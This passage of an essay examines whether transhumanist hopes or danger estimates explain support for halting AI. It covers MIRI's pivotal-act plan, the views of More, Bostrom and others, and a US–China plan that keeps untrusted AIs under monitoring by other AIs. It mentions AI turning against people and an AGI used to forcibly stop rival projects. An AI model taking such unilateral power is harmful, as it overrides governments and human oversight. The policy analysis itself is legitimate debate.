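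The older plan also went beyond a single act. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought the operators of the first task AI would have to watch every other AGI project so closely that it would be simpler and safer to do any further work on their own system. They would have had the power to stop anyone else from doing something that might destroy the world. This would have amounted to a worldwide ban on AGI development by anyone except those operators.

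So MIRI did not object in principle to stopping AI everywhere, by force and against the developers' wishes. The values explanation is wrong if it means that MIRI valued technological freedom too much to want a halt.

A version based on the wish for superintelligence still holds, because the two plans differ in who is exempt. After a pivotal act, the people who had stopped everyone else would still have an AGI and could go on to build a better one. Yudkowsky wanted those people to be committed to a transhumanist future. Under a halt, nobody would have an AGI, and governments would decide what came next. Someone who longed for superintelligence could therefore strongly favor a pivotal act and dread a halt, but someone who merely thought treaties were hopeless would also choose a pivotal act. MIRI's enthusiasm for pivotal acts therefore can't show which of these reasons it had.

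If a treaty collapses, the race resumes and alignment researchers can still try a pivotal act, but if a pivotal act goes wrong because the AGI is not aligned, everyone dies. Suppose each plan has a 10% chance of success. Trying a treaty first and then a pivotal act gives a 19% chance (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that a campaign would spoil the later attempt. If it cut that attempt's chance to 5%, the total would still be 14.5%. But if the treaty's own chance were only 1%, the total would be about 6%, which is worse than the 10% chance from skipping the campaign. On these figures, the campaign is worthwhile if a treaty has a little more than a 5% chance, so even someone who expected it to fail might have had reason to try.

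Yudkowsky had an argument that seemed to rule out any such alternative. In *AGI Ruin* he denied that there were any "pivotal weak acts", meaning things people could do with an AI too weak to be dangerous that would still prevent all other AGI. He reasoned that if people could solve the problem without a powerful AI, they could do so now, but they can't, because other actors don't want to be stopped and are about as powerful as anyone trying to stop them. This is convincing for a nonprofit or a company. It is much less so for the United States and China acting together, since they have far more power than any developer and would mainly have to worry about each other. He seems to have been thinking about what a single project could do to the rest of the world, and his argument leaves out cooperation between the strongest governments.

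He also said openly that he kept some of his thinking private. He used burning GPUs as an example so that he could truthfully deny advocating it. Every real candidate he knew of for stopping other people's AI was outside the "Overton window", the range of policies people can propose publicly and still be taken seriously. If he held those candidates back, MIRI's silence about a halt may also have been partly due to how calling for one would sound.

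### What other safety researchers thought in 2022

MIRI's assumptions were common among people who worried about AI. In August 2022, Scott Alexander asked in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* why safety researchers got on so well with the companies they feared. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which environmentalists and oil company employees went to the same parties and often took jobs on the other side. That December, three months before the TIME article, Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, listed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* Alexander's reasons and others she had heard.

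| Reason not to slow AI down | Reported by | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful companies or countries would build it first | Alexander | Feasibility |
| Coordinating the whole world is too hard | Alexander | Feasibility |
| A campaign would cost safety researchers their friends and influence in the AI companies | Alexander | Mostly feasibility |
| Too few people can be persuaded, and regulators don't understand advanced AI | Grace | Feasibility |
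| Everyone would just die a few years later | Grace | Feasibility |
| Faster progress may be safer, or AI may reduce other dangers | Grace | Neither, since it denies that delay reduces risk |
| People alive now might miss a very long and happy life | Grace | Values |
| It is painful to side against technology | Grace | Values |
| Working out how to create minds is a fascinating project | Grace | Values |
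| It is uncomfortable to obstruct other people's work | Grace | Neither, since it is a dislike of conflict |

Most of the reasons that people offered as arguments were about feasibility. Grace listed the table's three reasons about values separately, among motives that people were less ready to endorse. These had come up at least once in her conversations or seemed to her to influence people. She did not count how many people held them or attribute them to MIRI. Still, she knew these people well, and people admit to practical reasons more readily than to hoping that they themselves will live forever, so the values explanation is probably true of some safety researchers. It is less clear whether it is true of Yudkowsky, who had wished in 2013 for an extra 20 years.

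Grace was unsure whether anyone should try to slow AI down, but she thought "probably" was a sensible first guess. It bothered her that people tended to answer "of course not" and then stop thinking about it. She made fun of those who had believed they could build a godlike machine and turn the world into a paradise, but who thought it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. Pessimism alone doesn't explain that view, since a pessimist would have doubted both plans.

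Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contains a defence of this apparent inconsistency. The leader of a small project can choose its members for their talent, whereas a treaty depends on millions of people nobody chose. But this defence weakens as the project's chances of success fall, and by 2022 MIRI had very little hope left that any project would succeed.

Grace also gave examples of valuable technologies that people have held back without a world government, including nuclear power, some kinds of medical research, and human cloning. Biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. Yudkowsky could have known about nearly all of these examples in 2008, when he wrote that halting a technology tends to require an impossible degree of unanimity. Human cloning is especially hard to reconcile with that claim. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996,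 and a laboratory does not need a huge, visible facility to attempt the same with a person, yet nobody is known to have done it.

AI is a harder case than human cloning because far more money and military power depend on it. Restraints on cloning or gene editing can also survive a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison, and most of the world continued to refuse to edit embryos for pregnancies. But Yudkowsky thought that one defector with an AGI would kill everyone, so he didn't think a near-perfect halt would be enough.

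## Whether others with the same hopes want a halt

If transhumanist hopes kept MIRI from seeking a halt, they should have affected other people similarly. Most transhumanists would then oppose a halt, and most supporters of one would not share those hopes. If estimates of the danger matter more, transhumanists would disagree about a halt, and those who think superintelligence is more dangerous would be more likely to want one.

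### Transhumanists against a halt

Max More, a philosopher, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and did much to found the movement whose mailing list Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. More called the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 a "terrible idea" and thought tougher measures would be worse. According to Cannon (2023) in *AI Apocalypse*, More expected China and Russia to ignore a moratorium. He also thought that computer hardware would keep improving during a moratorium, so AI would advance in a sudden jump once it ended, and that medical research and life extension would suffer.

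More also doubted that a superintelligence would harm people. He noted that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and have kept getting it wrong. He thought AIs might gain from trading with humans even if the AIs were better at everything, and that many AIs with conflicting goals would keep any one of them from taking over.

David Wood, another transhumanist, disputed this estimate. More had listed eight conditions, borrowed from another writer, that must all hold before AI could cause a catastrophe. If each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all eight do is about 6% (0.7⁸). Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways, so the risks add up. Four independent dangers of 10% each give about a 34% chance that at least one occurs. More answered that he too had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities, and that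 his list concerned one doom scenario. He also denied wanting to rush. He would hold AI companies liable for harm, which would slow them down, but he expected any central regulator to serve its own interests or the industry's.

Ray Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 letter either. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion and that those who paused could fall far behind those who didn't. He wanted to address safety concerns in a more targeted way, without delaying benefits to medicine, education and renewable energy. Someone with no interest in immortality could give all these reasons. But he rejected a six-month pause, and his statement doesn't show what he would want if he thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

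More and Yudkowsky debated the question in January 2026 at an online event held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky said, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This is mostly right about More, who argued that blocking AI would cause deaths because everyone is dying of ageing. A superintelligence that killed everyone would not prevent those deaths, so his argument depends on predicting that it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

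More's other argument in the debate was that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. But Yudkowsky was willing to enforce a ban with airstrikes. More's argument was partly about values, since two people could agree about the danger from AI and still disagree about whether avoiding it is worth that much coercion.

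Some transhumanists disagree with Yudkowsky about what the future should contain. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a review of the debate, calls for people to think of AIs as "mind children" and accept that humans and AIs will never be fully aligned. The economist Robin Hanson has long held a similar view, that AIs would be humanity's descendants and that descendants' values always drift from their ancestors'. Hanson also thinks it unlikely that one AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, as he argued against Yudkowsky in 2008. He therefore sees less danger than Yudkowsky does and is less troubled by some of the possible outcomes.

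More has since come to expect less of AI. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More doubts that current designs will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, a halt would prevent less harm than Yudkowsky thinks, but also delay fewer of the benefits More hopes for.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom has warned about superintelligence for decades, but he has also made the most detailed case for building it fairly soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

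He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a superintelligence could add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

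People could also wait while researchers make it safer. Let *p* be the risk of building it today, *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400). In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the result for a few values.

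| Risk of building it today | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if the risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | None |
| 50% | 9 years | None |
| 95% | 15 years | 31 years |

So someone who cares only about how long living people will live should still want to wait decades if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky thinks and research is slow. The 31-year wait is about as long as MIRI's plan for gene-edited researchers would take. After those 31 years the risk would still be 69%, but going ahead would be the better choice in the model, because another year of waiting would lose more life to ordinary deaths than another year of research would save. MIRI's governance team thinks even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. In this model, the estimate of danger determines whether to wait at all, and values strongly affect when to stop waiting.

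Bostrom also considers more complicated models, many of which favour moving quickly until developers can build AGI and then pausing for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, since researchers could study the actual system. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. A tightly enforced international ban might become permanent because nobody could continue the research.

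In a 2023 interview, as summarised in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said that never building AGI would be tragic and that there was now a small chance of this happening. MIRI used almost the same words a few months later while asking for a halt.

The paper doesn't recommend a policy, and it counts only the interests of people alive today. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom also counted future generations and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom has not become less worried since then and still thinks building superintelligence too early could quite plausibly cause human extinction. The two papers' conclusions differ so much mainly because Bostrom counted different people in each, which makes them the clearest evidence among these cases that values can decide the question.

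Haggstrom objects that even people alive today want more than long lives for themselves. Many care about future generations, and he thinks most would be appalled if offered a chance of living to 1,000 in return for a substantial risk that AI kills everyone in 2030. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

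If people could slow ageing without a superintelligence, a long wait for one would conflict less with the hope of a long life. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year wait would then age people about as much as a wait of under ten years does now. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, uses similar reasoning. He wants donors to fund experiments on extending the lives of middle-aged mice, partly because success would make people less impatient for advanced AI.

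### Fear without support for a halt

Cannon, a religious transhumanist who hopes technology will raise the dead, generally agrees with Yudkowsky about the risk. But he rejects a moratorium and would rather spread power more widely. He thinks a moratorium "almost certainly" wouldn't stop secretive groups from building more powerful AI, because hardware is getting cheaper and algorithms are improving. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason in *AGI Ruin* in 2022 for thinking that people could not simply decide not to build AGI.

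Wood also takes the danger seriously but denies that people are doomed unless they stop all development of advanced AI. He wants regulators to let companies learn from small failures but to be far stricter where a failure could ruin the world. He compares people to travellers who see a beautiful valley across a dangerous river and should look for a safe place to cross. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the comparison, but they think finding a safe crossing will take a generation or more.

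### A delay until about 2040

The AI Futures Project, whose staff both want and fear superintelligence, proposes delaying it from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* describes the plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. When the project released the plan in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the staff do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

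Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take control of the supply of new AI chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when AIs would be about as able as the best human experts. The two countries would then pause and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy, people would keep them in guarded data centres and use other AIs to monitor them. Superintelligence would follow in about 2040 if the alignment work succeeded.

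Alexander gives several reasons for delaying by decades at most. Arms control agreements tend to collapse; the nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AIs. During a delay, people would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence could help prevent.

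Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is nearly as pessimistic as MIRI. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn against people, and that he did not expect researchers to solve the problems in time. He and his colleagues give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if governments adopted it, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, but he considers every alternative worse.

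Kokotajlo disagrees with MIRI mostly about who could solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on enhanced humans instead of AIs. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably could not do it in ten years, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few. The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 if the AIs needed that long, and notes that people would probably have conquered ageing by then.

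### Support from people with other aims

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. His essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable. He would allow systems with only one of these features and, with great care, some with two, so long as people stayed in control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He admits that achieving immortality and curing all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

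Aguirre argues that people can wait for superintelligence until someone can guarantee that it is safe, and that "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits. "Almost everyone" leaves out those who die during the wait, who are central to Bostrom's calculation. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a figure for the probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. This standard is about as strict as anything MIRI asks for, but he mainly wants to keep humans in charge, whereas MIRI hopes that the wait will end in a superintelligence.

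The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the call for a conditional ban that Dai cited against MIRI's earlier plan. Its signers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They plainly do not share a vision of the far future. The ban wouldn't cover ordinary AI, and a transhumanist could support it because it could end, so a signature is little evidence of what the signer hopes for. Yudkowsky and Soares's offer to work with people who would outlaw human enhancement also relies on agreement about policy between people with different hopes.

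Some people would go further and give up the transhumanist future. H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a world where nobody ever builds AGI, uploads a mind or lives much past 100, and asked why people couldn't accept it. H.F. noted that even Yudkowsky would not go that far. In January 2024, after discussing the post with others, H.F. added that permanently stopping technological progress was unrealistic, and that even a long pause in AI development might not be feasible.

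People who oppose transhumanism do not always support a halt. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* describes how some critics of longtermism argued, when the pause letter appeared, that its signatories had missed the point. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wanted governments to regulate the harm that companies were already doing, and thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from that harm.

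### Hopes and danger compared

The table sorts these people by their hopes and by how dangerous they think superintelligence is. It also includes Dai, an early supporter of delay, and Torres, who rejects transhumanism.

| | Sees a high danger of catastrophe | Sees a low danger, or doubts the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopes for a transhuman future** | *For a halt or long delay:* Yudkowsky, Soares, Dai, Kokotajlo. *Against or undecided:* Bostrom, Cannon, Wood | *Against:* More, Kurzweil, Hanson, the reviewer in Mindplex |
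| **Rejects that future or has other aims** | *For:* Aguirre, Torres, H.F. (who later doubted it was feasible) | *Not in favour:* Gebru |

Support for a halt correlates more closely with how dangerous people think AI is than with what they hope for. Nobody in the right-hand column wants a halt, and the transhumanists who do want one all think the danger is high. Hopes still seem to matter among those who think the danger is high. All three people in the lower left cell wanted a halt, but those in the upper left are divided. Of the three there who do not support one, only Bostrom argues from the value of longer lives for people alive today. Cannon thinks nobody could enforce a halt, and Wood thinks careful development could be safe enough.

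This pattern is fragile. Yudkowsky and Soares should not count as evidence, since their behaviour is what needs explaining. Without them, five of the eight people who see a high danger favour a halt or long delay, compared with none of the five who don't. Two of the nine transhumanists favour a halt or long delay, compared with three of the four others. The gap is 63 percentage points for danger and 53 for hopes, so adding one or two people could make the gap for hopes the larger one. The list is also far from a random sample, because it consists of people who felt strongly enough to write or debate, and several of them have influenced one another since the 1990s.

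The two beliefs may not be independent either. A person's longing for superintelligence may lead them to find reasons to think it safe, or may fade once they come to fear it. More's dislike of central control could make him doubt both that AI is dangerous and that a halt would be tolerable. In each case the person could honestly report a disagreement about facts, as Yudkowsky did in the debate, even though their values had shaped their beliefs.

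Comparing different people cannot separate these causes. It would be more informative to survey the same transhumanists every year, including those who have never published an opinion on AI, about their hopes, their estimate of the danger, and their support for a halt. The survey could show whether their support changes when their estimate of the danger changes but their hopes do not.
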